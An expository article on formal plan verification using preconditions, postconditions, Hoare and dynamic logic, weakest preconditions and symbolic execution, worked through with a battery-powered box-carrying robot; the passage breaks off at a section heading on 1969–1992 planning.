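# Checking AI plans with preconditions, postconditions and symbolic execution

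## What a precondition and postcondition say about a plan

In artificial intelligence, a plan is an arrangement of actions for a robot or a piece of software to carry out to reach a goal. Checking a plan means finding out, before it runs, whether it will reach that goal. One family of methods treats the plan as a computer program and specifies its effect with two logical formulas: a precondition, which must hold before the plan starts, and a postcondition, which will hold afterwards if the plan finishes. A proof that links the two covers every starting situation that satisfies the precondition, including those nobody thought to try.

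The approach grew out of work on the correctness of computer programs in the late 1960s. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted it for planning, robot programs and the languages they use to write software agents. In 2025 and 2026 they applied it to plans that language models produce. Some of these checks use symbolic execution, which follows a plan with symbols in place of concrete values. The checks rest on a small body of logic, most of it in place by 1976, that can be explained using one robot with one battery.

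### A robot, two actions and two plans

The robot's battery level b is a whole number from 0 to 100, and n is the number of boxes it still has to move. A state is a complete description of the facts that matter at one moment, here the values of b and n. In *Dynamic Logic*, Harel, Kozen and Tiuryn call it "an instantaneous description of reality". The state leaves out everything else, such as whether a box arrives broken, so a proof about b and n can't establish any of that.

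Two actions change the state. Each has a contract, that is, a precondition and a postcondition of its own:

- Charge has no precondition. Afterwards b is 100 and n is what it was before.
- Carry needs n to be at least 1 and b to be at least 10. Afterwards n is lower by 1 and b is lower by 10.

The words "n is what it was before" are a frame condition, the part of a specification that lists what must stay unchanged. In domains with hundreds of facts, such conditions became a research problem.

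A plan combines actions by sequence, tests, choice and loops. Plan A is "if b is below 20, charge; then carry". Plan B repeats plan A while n is above 0. Suppose plan B starts with b = 35 and n = 5. The robot carries two boxes, which lowers the battery to 15. It then charges and carries the other three boxes, and the plan ends with b = 70 and n = 0.

That run shows whether the plan works from one starting state. Each number of boxes can occur with 101 battery levels, and the number of boxes has no upper limit, so we can't check every starting state by running the plan. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) described programmers who tried a program on particular cases until they believed it would always work, and he estimated that this often took more than half the time of a project. He wanted to replace that belief with a deduction from the program's text.

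### Triples, partial correctness and total correctness

The triple {P} plan {Q} means that if the plan starts in any state where P holds and terminates, Q holds at the end. Hoare originally put the braces around the program. Apt and Olderog (2019) explain in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that later writers moved them to the formulas because this allows further assertions at any point in the program text.

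For plan A, the triple {n ≥ 1} A {b ≥ 10} is true. The robot either charges and ends at 90, or starts with at least 20 and ends with at least 10. The triple {n ≥ 1} A {b ≥ 20} is false because, when b = 20 and n = 1, the robot does not charge and ends at 10.

A triple places no restriction on what a program does when it starts in a state outside the precondition. Harel and colleagues remark that such a program could "loop infinitely or erase memory". Anyone who cares about those states has to widen the precondition to include them.

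A triple can also be true of a plan that never finishes. Suppose n is the number of boxes left to move and the plan is "while n is above 0, charge". If there are any boxes to move, the robot stays at the charger forever. The triple {n ≥ 0} while n > 0 do charge {n = 0} is still true, because the plan ends only if n was 0 at the start. Such a triple expresses partial correctness, which means that the postcondition holds if the plan terminates. Total correctness also requires the plan to terminate whenever it starts in a state that satisfies the precondition.

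Hoare's example, a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, has the same gap. It sets r to x and q to 0, and as long as y is no greater than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. He proved, with no precondition on the starting values, that on termination x = r + y × q and r is less than y. For y = 0 the program never stops, because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged. The theorem is still correct as a statement of partial correctness. Hoare wrote that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates, and that readers should add the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates" to every triple.

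The robot can also fail to reach a final state if it tries to carry with a flat battery. If the attempt simply fails, no run reaches an end, so {b = 0 and n = 5} carry {n = 0} is true under the literal definition. That result is no help to the robot's owner. The usual fix is to give carry a stricter rule than the definition of the triple, one that allows a proof only if the precondition of carry holds whenever the robot reaches that action.

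### From flowcharts to rules

The idea of annotating a program with claims about its variables is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. Apt and Olderog trace it to "Checking a Large Routine", a talk Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing proposed that the programmer make definite assertions that someone can check one at a time, and he demonstrated this on a program that computes factorials by repeated addition.

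Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made the method formal for flowcharts, diagrams whose arrows show how control passes between commands. He attached to each arrow a proposition that must be true whenever control passes along it. For each kind of command he gave a verification condition, a logical formula whose proof shows that if the proposition on the incoming arrow is true, the proposition on the outgoing arrow will be true. For example, a test of condition C has one incoming arrow, with proposition P, and two outgoing arrows. Its verification condition is that P and C imply the proposition on the "yes" arrow, and that P and not-C imply the proposition on the "no" arrow. If every command's verification condition is proved, then by induction on the number of commands executed, a true proposition at the entrance leads to a true proposition at the exit.

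Floyd added "if at all" whenever he wrote about control leaving a command. He treated termination separately, using a quantity that every step decreases and that cannot decrease forever. He also saw that if the programmer supplied propositions at the entrances and on one arrow in each innermost loop, a computer could work out the rest and try to prove the verification conditions.

Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text. Apt and Olderog point out that this lets the proof follow the structure of the program and makes it possible to handle constructs that fit badly into a flowchart, such as recursive procedures. The rules below are in modern notation, where α and β stand for any plans.

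- **Assignment.** {Q(x := e)} x := e {Q}, where Q(x := e) is the formula Q with the expression e in place of every x.
- **Sequence.** From {P} α {R} and {R} β {Q}, infer {P} α; β {Q}.
- **Test.** From {P and C} α {Q} and {P and not C} β {Q}, infer {P} if C then α else β {Q}.
- **Consequence.** From {P} α {Q}, infer {P′} α {Q′}, provided that P′ implies P and Q implies Q′.
- **Loop.** From {I and C} α {I}, infer {I} while C do α {I and not C}.

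Hoare's paper has no separate rule for a test; the one above restates Floyd's condition.

The rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition to the precondition. Charge is the assignment b := 100, so whatever must be true of b after charging must be true of 100 before it. Substituting 100 for b in the postcondition b ≥ 10 gives 100 ≥ 10, which is true in every state, so {true} charge {b ≥ 10} holds. The substitution doesn't affect n, so the frame condition on n needs no extra work. The backward rule also avoids the extra variable that Floyd's forward rule needed for the assigned variable's old value.

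The carry action requires n ≥ 1 and b ≥ 10, and it subtracts 1 from n and 10 from b. Its strict rule is {n ≥ 1 and b ≥ 10 and Q(n := n − 1, b := b − 10)} carry {Q}, where Q(n := n − 1, b := b − 10) is the postcondition Q with n replaced by n − 1 and b replaced by b − 10.

The loop rule depends on a loop invariant, a formula I that holds before the loop and after each pass through it. If a single pass preserves I, any number of passes will, including none. When the loop ends, its condition C is false, so I and not-C both hold.

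### Proof that plan B moves every box

Let I be the formula "n is at least 0 and b lies between 0 and 100". We want to prove {I} B {n = 0}. To do so, we show that one pass of plan A preserves I, which is easiest if we work backward from the end of the pass.

1. For I to hold after carry, the strict rule demands n ≥ 1, b ≥ 10, n − 1 ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ b − 10 ≤ 100 before it. Together these amount to a formula M: n ≥ 1 and 10 ≤ b ≤ 110. The figure of 110 is a by-product of the substitution, and no battery ever shows it.
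2. If b is below 20, the robot charges first. M with 100 in place of b reduces to n ≥ 1, and this follows from the loop condition n > 0. So {I and n > 0 and b < 20} charge {M}.
3. If b is at least 20, the robot does nothing before carrying. Here I and n > 0 and b ≥ 20 together imply that n ≥ 1 and 20 ≤ b ≤ 100, which implies M.
4. The test rule joins the two cases, and the sequence rule adds carry. The result is {I and n > 0} A {I}.
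5. The loop rule gives {I} B {I and not n > 0}.
6. A whole number that is at least 0 and not above 0 is 0, so by the rule of consequence {I} B {n = 0}.

The first half of the invariant, "n is at least 0", would have been enough to prove the result about the boxes. The second half, "b lies between 0 and 100", adds that the battery is within its range after every pass. Because the proof uses the strict rule for carry, it also shows that the robot never tries to carry unless there is a box to move and enough charge to move it.

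Checking a faulty plan shows where it fails. If the designer lowers the charging threshold from 20 to 5, the check fails at step 3 because b ≥ 10 does not follow from b ≥ 5. Any battery level from 5 to 9 is a counterexample. A threshold of 10 still passes, so the original 20 includes a margin that the contracts do not need. A handful of successful runs would be unlikely to reveal this.

Hoare saw a further use for such proofs in large programs. Once someone has proved the assertions about a subroutine, the proof can serve as a lemma wherever a program calls that subroutine, and any other subroutine that satisfies the same assertions can replace it. The same is true of actions. If the workshop fits a different charger that leaves b at 100 and n unchanged, the proof for plan B still holds, as long as the machinery behaves according to the contracts. Hoare made the corresponding reservation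 about compilers and hardware, which need a separate proof that they agree with the axioms.

### The least demanding precondition

A given postcondition can have many preconditions. For example, {n = 1 and b = 50} A {n = 0} and {n = 1} A {n = 0} are both true, but the second is more useful because it covers more states. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defined the most general one, the weakest precondition wp(α, Q). It holds in exactly those starting states from which α is sure to terminate in a state that satisfies Q. He described this as tightening Hoare's approach, in which a precondition only had to rule out wrong results and the program might still fail to stop. Apt and Olderog think Hoare's backward rule for assignment probably gave Dijkstra the idea of working backwards through every kind of statement.

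For plans without loops, finding the weakest precondition is a calculation:

- wp(x := e, Q) is Q(x := e), the same substitution as in Hoare's rule.
- wp(α; β, Q) is wp(α, wp(β, Q)): first go back through β, then through α.
- wp(if C then α else β, Q) is wp(α, Q) in states where C is true and wp(β, Q) in states where it is false.
- wp(carry, Q) is the precondition in the strict rule for carry.

Suppose the owner wants the battery to be at 50 or more after one pass of plan A. Working backward through carry gives n ≥ 1 and b ≥ 60. If the robot charges first, the condition on b always holds and only n ≥ 1 remains. The weakest precondition is therefore that n is at least 1 and that b is either below 20 or at least 60. A robot with a half-full battery fails this condition, even though a nearly empty one can meet it by charging first. The condition is not obvious, but the calculation gives it without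 any search.

The weakest precondition is harder to define for a loop. Dijkstra used a series of conditions H₀, H₁, H₂, ..., where Hₖ guarantees that the loop ends after at most k passes in a state that satisfies Q. H₀ holds when Q is true and the loop condition is false. Each later Hₖ holds when H₀ does, or when the loop condition is true and one pass is certain to end in a state that satisfies Hₖ₋₁. For plan B and the postcondition n = 0, H₀ is n = 0. H₁ is "n is 0 or 1", since one pass of plan A turns 1 into 0 at any battery level. In general, Hₖ is 0 ≤ n ≤ k. The weakest precondition is that Hₖ holds for some k, which here means n ≥ 0. This result is stronger than the one from Hoare's rules because it also guarantees that plan B finishes from every state in which n ≥ 0.

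The calculation worked because the pattern in the Hₖ was easy to spot. When the pattern is hard to spot, Dijkstra's alternative is to use an invariant and a variant, which is a quantity that decreases with each pass through the loop and cannot decrease forever. For plan B, the variant is n.

Weakest preconditions obey what Dijkstra called the "Law of the Excluded Miracle": wp(α, false) is false, because no plan can finish in a state where a contradiction holds. By contrast, the triple {P} α {false} is true whenever α never finishes from P. Weakest preconditions also obey a law for plans in which every step has only one possible outcome. If such a plan is sure to establish "P or Q" from a given state, it is sure to establish P or sure to establish Q. This can fail when a plan leaves a choice open. Suppose a plan allows the robot either to charge or to carry when b = 50 and n = 1. Then "b =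 100 or n = 0" is certain afterwards, but neither b = 100 nor n = 0 is certain on its own.

### Plans inside formulas

A triple puts a plan between two formulas, but the triple is not itself a formula that can go inside another. Vaughan Pratt removed this restriction at MIT by using modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". Students in one of his courses suggested the link, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic*. Pratt's *Semantical Considerations on Floyd-Hoare Logic* (1976) turned each plan α into a pair of logical operators. The formula [α]Q, "box α Q", means that Q holds after every terminating run of α from the present state. The formula ⟨α⟩Q, "diamond α Q", means that Q holds after at least one such run. Either operator can be defined from the other, because ⟨α⟩Q is equivalent to not [α] not Q.

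To make this exact, Pratt took a program to be a relation between states, that is, a set of pairs in which the first member is a state where a run can begin and the second a state where that run can end. Charge contains a pair from every (b, n) to (100, n). Carry contains a pair from (b, n) to (b − 10, n − 1) if n ≥ 1 and b ≥ 10, and no pair from any other state. Compound plans are relations as well:

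- α; β links x to y if α links x to some state z and β links z to y.
- α ∪ β, a free choice, contains all the pairs of α and all the pairs of β.
- P?, a test, links each state in which P is true to itself and contains nothing else.
- α∗, iteration, links x to y if some finite number of runs of α, possibly none, leads from x to y.

Ordinary program constructs abbreviate combinations of these four. "If C then α else β" is (C?; α) ∪ ((not C)?; β), and "while C do α" is (C?; α)∗; (not C)?. Plan B, written out, is ((n > 0)?; A)∗; (n ≤ 0)?.

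With relations in hand, [α]Q is true in a state x if Q is true in every state to which α links x. The triple {P} α {Q} is then the formula "P implies [α]Q", and to assert the triple is to assert that this formula is true in every state. Four axioms take compound plans apart:

- [α; β]Q is equivalent to [α][β]Q.
- [α ∪ β]Q is equivalent to [α]Q and [β]Q.
- [P?]Q is equivalent to "P implies Q".
- [α∗]Q is equivalent to Q and [α][α∗]Q.

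The fourth only unrolls a loop by one pass, so dynamic logic also has an induction rule, which lets us infer "Q implies [α∗]Q" from "Q implies [α]Q". Here Q is the loop invariant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives Hoare's rules for sequence, loops and consequence from these principles, so dynamic logic generalises his system. His rule for assignment needs a richer version of the logic, with variables and values.

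Plan A shows how the axioms work and how the box differs from Dijkstra's weakest precondition. For the postcondition n = 0, the axiom for sequence turns [A](n = 0) into [if b < 20 then charge][carry](n = 0). By the axioms for choice and test, this means that [charge][carry](n = 0) must hold if b < 20, and [carry](n = 0) must hold if b ≥ 20. In both cases carry begins with enough battery, so it links the state to one with n = 0 exactly when n is 1. When n is 0, carry links the state to no other state, so a claim about every terminating run is true because there are none. Therefore [A](n = 0) is n ≤ 1, while wp(A, n = 0) is n = 1. They differ when no boxes are left, because plan A cannot finish from there.

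In *Nondeterminism in Logics of Programs*, Harel and Pratt later extended dynamic logic to also cover Dijkstra's weakest preconditions. They distinguished two kinds of unfinished computation, those that run forever and those that fail. A robot that circles the warehouse forever is an example of the first kind, and a robot whose battery has gone flat in front of a box is an example of the second.

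### A statement that no triple can make

The formula "n ≥ 0 implies ⟨B⟩(n = 0)" means that from any state in which n is not negative, plan B has a run that ends with every box moved. No triple about plan B expresses this. Pratt's reason is that a triple is true of a plan if it is true of every pair in the plan's relation, so it stays true when pairs are removed. Removing all of them leaves the relation of a plan that never terminates, which satisfies every triple. Any triple that is true of plan B is therefore also true of a robot that turns in circles and never finishes, while the diamond formula is false of that robot.

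The operators [ ] and ⟨ ⟩ are parts of ordinary formulas, so one can follow another. For example, "n ≥ 1 implies [charge]⟨carry⟩true" means that if at least one box is waiting, the robot will always be able to carry after it has charged. Here ⟨carry⟩true means that the precondition of carry is met.

For a deterministic plan such as plan B, "P implies ⟨α⟩Q" amounts to total correctness, because the plan has only one run from any given starting state. The diamond is weaker for plans with choices, since it requires only one possible run to end well. If a plan offers a free choice between plan B and charging forever, ⟨α⟩(n = 0) is still true, although the robot may never move a box. Guaranteeing the result of a plan with choices requires a formula about all runs and a separate proof that every run ends.

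Neither operator describes what happens during a run, since a relation contains only the run's start and end states. Harel and colleagues consider this reasonable for programs that should halt and deliver a result, but inadequate for those that should keep going, such as operating systems. Pratt's partial solution is to leave off the test that ends the loop. The formula [((n > 0)?; A)∗](0 ≤ b ≤ 100) means that the battery is within its range after any number of passes, whether or not the robot ever finishes.

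### What a machine can decide

How much of the checking a computer can do depends on how much the formulas describe. In propositional dynamic logic, which Fischer and Ladner introduced in 1979, basic facts and basic actions are single letters with no internal structure. "Battery low" may be p and charge may be a, but the logic has no built-in connection between them. A computer can determine in finite time whether any given formula is true in some state of some system. To prove a formula valid, it checks that the formula's negation is unsatisfiable. The search is finite because every satisfiable formula is satisfiable in a system whose number of states is at most exponential in the formula's length. In the worst case, the time also grows exponentially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the lower bound to Fischer and Ladner and the matching upper bound to Pratt, so no method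 can be fundamentally faster on all formulas. The axioms are also complete, meaning they can prove every valid propositional formula. Krister Segerberg proposed them in 1977 but then found a flaw in his completeness proof. Rohit Parikh published what the encyclopedia regards as the first sound proof in 1978.

In the robot example, propositional reasoning can prove that "n is above 0" is false after plan B, because this follows from the form of the loop, whatever its body does. Proving that n is then 0 rather than −3 requires a logic with variables, arithmetic and assignment, because the result depends on what carry does to a number.

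Pratt showed that, even with first-order data of this kind, checking a triple about a loop-free plan of tests and assignments reduces to checking a single formula in the underlying logic that doesn't mention the plan. For plan A, that formula contains only comparison, addition and subtraction of whole numbers, and decision procedures exist for this part of arithmetic.

Once plans contain loops over numbers, no proof system can prove every true triple. Pratt's argument uses Marvin Minsky's two-counter machine, which can only raise or lower each counter by one and test it for zero, yet can carry out any computation. A warehouse robot with two piles of boxes that may grow without limit could imitate it. The triple {P} α {false} is true exactly when α never terminates from P. If a proof system could list every true triple about this machine, we could run the machine on any input while reading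 the list, and eventually either the machine would halt or the triple saying that it never halts would appear. That would solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible, so no such proof system exists. Pratt found that the same difficulty arises without arithmetic, when a loop repeats the assignment x := f(x) for an unspecified function f.

Stephen Cook supplied a partial remedy, which Pratt restated in terms of relations. If the language of the formulas includes addition and multiplication of the natural numbers, then for every true triple {P} α∗ {R} the language contains an invariant, meaning a formula that P implies, that each run of α preserves, and that implies R. The loop rule therefore never fails for lack of a suitable formula. The incompleteness comes from arithmetic, because no proof system can prove every arithmetical truth. An invariant can also exist without anyone having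 found a usable one. Dijkstra thought designing a test was reasonably straightforward, but he said that for a loop the programmer has to come up with the invariant and the variant, which he called "invention".

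## Symbolic execution: following a plan on unknown values

A plan without loops needs no invariant. A computer can check it by stepping through its actions in order, as a robot would, but with symbols in place of the battery level and the number of boxes. King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, presented this technique as a middle ground between testing and proof. Proof was more thorough than testing, but King judged that the proof methods of his day were not ready for routine use.

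In King's method each input is a symbol instead of a number, and each assignment computes a formula over the symbols. A program that adds three inputs returns α₁ + α₂ + α₃, so a single run covers all integers. A test complicates matters because its outcome can depend on the inputs. King therefore added a path condition to the state, a formula that describes which starting values lead down the present branch. It begins as "true". At each test, the system puts the current symbolic values into the test's condition and compares the result with the path condition:

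- If the path condition implies the result, every run that gets this far takes the "yes" branch, and the system follows it.
- If the path condition implies the negation, every such run takes the "no" branch.
- If it implies neither, some runs go each way. The system forks, adds the condition to one path condition and its negation to the other, and follows both branches.

### Plan A with unknown starting values

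Plan A is "if b is below 20, charge; then carry". It starts with b = β and n = ν, where β is between 0 and 100 and ν is at least 1. The owner wants one box moved and some charge left over, so the postcondition is "n = ν − 1 and b is at least 10". The path condition doesn't determine whether β < 20, so the run forks at the test.

| Point in the plan | Path 1 | Path 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the path condition | β < 20 | β ≥ 20 |
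| Before carry | b = 100, n = ν | b = β, n = ν |
| What carry needs | ν ≥ 1 and 100 ≥ 10 | ν ≥ 1 and β ≥ 10 |
| After carry | b = 90, n = ν − 1 | b = β − 10, n = ν − 1 |

On both paths, the path condition implies the precondition of carry. The postcondition holds on path 1 because 90 is at least 10, and on path 2 because β ≥ 20 implies β − 10 ≥ 10. These two paths cover 101 battery levels and any number of boxes.

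King trusts such a result because the forks form a tree in which every finished path has at least one actual input that follows it, and no input follows two paths. Putting numbers into the symbolic result also gives the same answer as an ordinary run on those numbers. For example, with β = 35 and ν = 5, path 2 gives b = 25 and n = 4, the same battery level and box count the robot would have after an ordinary run. If the tree is finite and the programmer has supplied a precondition and a postcondition, following every path is "exactly the same process" as proving the program correct, in King's words.

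Suppose the designer lowers the charging threshold from 20 to 10. Path 2 then has the path condition β ≥ 10. The robot can still carry, but the postcondition requires β − 10 ≥ 10, which the path condition does not guarantee. The checker searches for a value that satisfies the path condition but violates the postcondition, and finds one in any β from 10 to 19. From β = 12, for example, the robot carries its box and ends with b = 2. The same threshold was enough for plan B, whose specification required only an empty pile and a battery within its range. The counterexample therefore shows that the plan conflicts with this particular postcondition, and the owner has to decide which to change.

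Ten of the 101 battery levels expose the fault, so a few random trials might find it too. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes a harder case, a backdoor in a program's login check that only very specific inputs trigger. Random trials would probably miss it, but a symbolic run forks when it reaches the test for the secret input.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula about numbers and other data, now searches for the counterexample. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) credits these solvers with making symbolic execution practical. Course slides from the University of Washington date its practical use from 2005, almost thirty years after King's paper.

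King's own system, EFFIGY, could also be useful without a postcondition. He gave it a binary search program and five array elements with symbolic values in ascending order. The run had eleven possible endings. In five, the search found its target at one of the five positions, and in six, it found that the target belonged in one of the gaps before, between and after them. A programmer could judge each outcome. King then replaced the positions 1 to 5 with N to N + 4 and got eleven matching endings, so the program did not depend on any special property of the numbers 1 to 5.

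### Removing the plan from the formula

At any point on a path, the path condition and the current values together form a symbolic state, a formula describing every state possible there. After charging on path 1, the symbolic state is "0 ≤ β < 20, ν ≥ 1, b = 100 and n = ν". SOTERIA, a system that checks a language model's plan before any tool call, also uses symbolic states.

Dynamic logic can express this bookkeeping inside a proof. KeY, a verification tool for Java programs in development since 1999, starts from a formula with a program inside a box or diamond, removes the first instruction, and records its effect in front of the operator as an update. The update {b := 100} sets b to 100 in the state where we evaluate whatever follows it. Unlike a program, an update always terminates. Platzer, in *Reasoning about While Programs with Dynamic Logic*, calls updates "lazy" assignments because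 KeY substitutes their values into the postcondition only after it has removed the whole program.

For plan A, write Q for "n = ν − 1 and b ≥ 10". The arrow ⟹ separates the assumptions from the goal, and the proof starts from

0 ≤ b ≤ 100, n = ν, ν ≥ 1 ⟹ [if b < 20 then charge; carry]Q.

This has to hold in every state, so b can serve as its own unknown starting value and β is unnecessary.

1. The rule for tests splits the proof. One goal gains the assumption b < 20 and has [charge; carry]Q left to prove. The other gains b ≥ 20 and has [carry]Q left.
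2. In the first goal, charge leaves the box and becomes an update: {b := 100}[carry]Q.
3. The strict rule for carry requires a proof that its precondition holds here. With 100 in place of b, this is n ≥ 1 and 100 ≥ 10, which is true.
4. Carry then becomes an update too: {b := 100}{n := n − 1 ∥ b := b − 10}Q. The sign ∥ means that both changes happen at once.
5. KeY merges the updates. The second value of b overwrites the first, which leaves {n := n − 1 ∥ b := 90}Q.
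6. Substitution into Q gives n − 1 = ν − 1 and 90 ≥ 10, which follows from n = ν.

The second goal reduces in the same way to n − 1 = ν − 1 and b − 10 ≥ 10, which its assumptions imply. Both formulas now contain only arithmetic, with no plan left to execute, so KeY's own proof rules or an external solver can finish the proof.

Dijkstra's calculation works through a plan from the end to the start. KeY works forwards, but its final substitution still yields a weakest precondition, as Ahrendt, Beckert and colleagues point out in *The Many Uses of Dynamic Logic*, their review of tools based on this logic. Planning researchers call the two directions regression and progression. Working forwards lets the checker use what it has already established. Suppose plan A runs twice and the robot charges the first time. The battery is then at 90 at the second test, so the checker can discard the branch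 on which the robot charges again.

### Stepping over an action by its contract

The checker computed the effects of charge and carry because both are assignments. It can't do this for an action whose code belongs to a supplier, or for a physical process that no code describes exactly. Suppose the workshop buys a charger whose contract requires b to be below 50 beforehand and guarantees that afterwards b is between 80 and 100 and n is unchanged.

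Gladisch (2008), in *(Method) Contracts*, derives a rule for this situation with two obligations. We must prove that the action's precondition holds when the plan reaches it, and that the rest of the plan succeeds from any state that satisfies the action's postcondition. In plan A, β < 20 implies β < 50, which proves the first. For the second, the checker gives the battery a fresh symbol κ and assumes only that 80 ≤ κ ≤ 100. Carry can run because κ ≥ 10. It leaves b = κ − 10, which is at least 70, so the postcondition holds whatever level the charger reaches.

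A vaguer contract can make the check fail for a good plan. If the supplier guarantees only that the battery is higher than before, the checker may assume only κ > β. When β is 0, κ could be 1, which is too low for the robot to carry. The check would fail at this point even if every charger the supplier built filled the battery to 100.

Leaving out the frame condition has a similar result. If the contract does not mention n, the checker must also give n a fresh symbol, and it can no longer prove that n ends at ν − 1. *The Java Verification Tool KeY* (Beckert, Bubel and colleagues, 2025) defines the contract of a method, Java's name for a subroutine, as a precondition and a postcondition. The contract can also specify the memory locations the method may change (the frame condition), the locations its result may depend on, and a quantity that decreases with each recursive call. If the contract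 omits the frame condition, KeY assumes that the method may change any location visible to it.

One proof then covers every call to a sub-plan, as Hoare foresaw for subroutines. Without that proof, the checker would have to work through all of the sub-plan's forks again at each call. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy with Block and Loop Contracts for Deductive Program Verification* extends the idea to any block of code inside a method, so programmers don't have to split a working program into small methods just to make it provable.

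According to the KeY project's *Supported Java Features*, KeY reports an error when a program uses a library whose code it doesn't have, but an extension can create stand-in contracts for the missing methods. An unproved contract is an assumption, so proofs that use these stand-ins are only as reliable as the stand-ins themselves.

### Two ways through a loop

The most direct way to handle a loop is to unroll it. Platzer's rule replaces "while C do α" with "if C then (α; while C do α)", so the checker can symbolically execute one pass and leave the rest of the loop for later. If the precondition limits the number of passes, repeated unrolling eventually finishes and the result is a proof. Otherwise, the checker has to stop at some bound.

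A robot starts with a full battery and follows the plan "while n is above 0, carry". The first ten passes take the battery level b from 100 to 0, with enough charge for carry each time. On the eleventh pass b is 0 and carry fails. The plan therefore fails whenever ν is 11 or more, but a checker that unrolls the loop ten times reports no error, and nothing in its results shows that one more pass would find the fault.

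Hoare's loop rule uses an invariant to remove the bound, and symbolic execution can prove that one pass of the loop preserves the invariant. For plan B the invariant is "n is at least 0 and b lies between 0 and 100". The checker first proves that the invariant holds when the loop begins. It then replaces every variable that the loop changes with a fresh symbol, say b = κ and n = μ, and assumes only the invariant and the loop condition μ > 0. One symbolic run of plan A from there follows the same two paths as before, and the invariant holds at the end of both. Because κ and μ could be the values at the start of any pass, this one run covers every pass. *Symbolic Execution and Proof of Properties* (Pezzè and Young, 2007) describes this as cutting an infinite number of paths into segments that run from one assertion to the next, so that a finite number of proofs covers every path.

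Using fresh symbols discards everything about the earlier passes except what the invariant states. Suppose the invariant for the plan that only carries is "n is at least 0". Then κ may be 0, so the check fails. It fails even if the owner promises never to leave more than ten boxes, which would make the plan correct. The proof also needs the invariant to include b ≥ 10 × n, which means there is enough charge for all the remaining boxes. Then μ ≥ 1 implies κ ≥ 10, so the robot can carry a box. Afterwards κ − 10 ≥ 10 × (μ − 1), so the added condition still holds. At the start the condition is 100 ≥ 10 × ν, which is equivalent to the owner's promise.

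In his teaching material on KeY, Schreiner notes that the user typically has to provide the invariants. A failed proof therefore doesn't show whether the plan or the invariant is at fault, but a run that violates the specification on actual values shows that the plan is.

Real programs also leave loops in ways that the simple rule does not cover. *RustyDL* (Drodt and Hähnle, 2026) adapts KeY's logic to Rust, whose compiler turns every loop into an endless one with an exit inside. Such a loop has no condition at the top for a proof rule to use. The *RustyDL* rule runs the body once from fresh values and records in an extra variable whether that pass left the loop. The proof must then establish the postcondition if the pass left the loop, and the invariant if it did not. A plan that the robot may abandon halfway through a pass, perhaps because a sensor has failed, would need similar treatment.

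### When the paths multiply

Every fork can double the number of paths. If a plan tests whether each of 20 doors is open, and the doors are independent, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths. With 30 doors, there are more than a billion.

Tests that depend on each other produce far fewer paths. Suppose there are plenty of boxes and plan A runs repeatedly from an unknown battery level β. Once the robot has charged, its battery level is a definite number, so later tests of it don't fork. The first charge comes within the first ten passes whatever the value of β, so there are never more than ten paths, however long the plan runs. To keep the number this low, the checker must detect impossible branches as soon as they arise. Ahrendt and colleagues list this early detection as one advantage of executing programs inside a logic.

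Some forks do not appear in the program's text. When a Rust program adds two 32-bit numbers, the result may be too large to store, so Drodt and Hähnle's rule splits the proof into a case where the sum fits and a case where the program halts with an error. Reading an array also splits the proof, according to whether the position exists. Beckert and colleagues report the size of two proofs about a small method in Java's standard library that looks for an object in a list. Proving that the method gives the right answer took KeY about 1,750 steps with 15 case distinctions, and proving the frame condition took about 6,700 steps with 50. KeY completed both proofs automatically, in about 0.6 and 2.4 seconds.

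Another way to limit the growth is to merge branches that have reached the same point in the plan. KeY can do this, and the KeY project's *Program Verification* page describes the feature, called state merging, as a way to make proof trees smaller. After plan A, an exact merger of the two branches would be "n = ν − 1, and b is 90 if β < 20 and β − 10 otherwise". This leaves one path, but the solver must still handle the case distinction, which is now in the formula.

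A looser, simpler merger is "n = ν − 1 and b is between 10 and 90". It still implies the postcondition but loses the connection between β and b, so we could no longer prove that a robot that starts with at least 60 ends with at least 50. Pezzè and Young, who discuss such weakening for single paths, warn that choosing what to keep requires understanding why the program works, which no tool can work out from the source code. They add that values satisfying the weaker formula may not make the program follow that path, so an apparent counterexample needs checking.

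Tools that only look for errors can leave some paths unexplored. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* groups their techniques into narrowing the part of the program they examine, combining symbolic execution with other kinds of analysis, and using heuristics to choose which path to follow next. If a search skips paths and finds no errors, that is weak evidence that the program is correct.

### What "without running the plan" spares

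A symbolic check doesn't move a robot, so it can't drain a battery or drop a box. It can also cover cases that would be hard to set up. Ahrendt and colleagues describe how researchers used KeY to examine the linked list in Java's standard library and found that it breaks when a list has more than 2³¹ (about two billion) elements. TimSort, the library's method for sorting collections of objects, crashed on certain large collections. Researchers fixed both programs and verified the new versions with KeY.

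The checker must still execute every step of the plan, using formulas instead of numbers, so it needs a correct description of what each action does. King assumed whole numbers of unlimited size, and the fault in the linked list could not have appeared under that assumption. KeY found it because its rules describe Java's limited integers. For a robot, the equivalent would be a contract for the carry action that allows for a slipping wheel.

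King noted that the solver, in his case a theorem prover, may fail to show that a test has only one possible outcome. His system would then follow a path that no real run could take, and any error it found there would be a false alarm.

People also still have work to do. *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts* (2025) translates legal agreements into Java and gives them to KeY, which proved all of the paper's examples automatically. To make this possible, the paper covers only agreements whose cycles do not overlap, and it acknowledges that this limits its generality. For harder programs, the user has to guide the proof. According to *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification* (2026), this takes a great deal of expertise in the program, the logic and KeY's rules.

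Ahrendt and colleagues know of only three major verification systems that use dynamic logic: KeY, the older KIV, and KeYmaera X, which handles machines whose motion follows differential equations. They develop KeY, so they are not neutral when they call these tools competitive, but their largest recent example is substantial. They verified a modern sorting program of about 900 lines of Java without changing its source code. The Rust version of KeY is still a prototype that covers part of the language. KeY itself does not support multithreading, so it could not check a Java program that controls two robots from concurrent threads.

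## Plans treated as programs, 1969 to 1992

KeY and similar tools check an existing plan, whereas a planner has to find one. In the late 1960s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) tried to do both with a single theorem-proving program.

### Reading a plan off a proof

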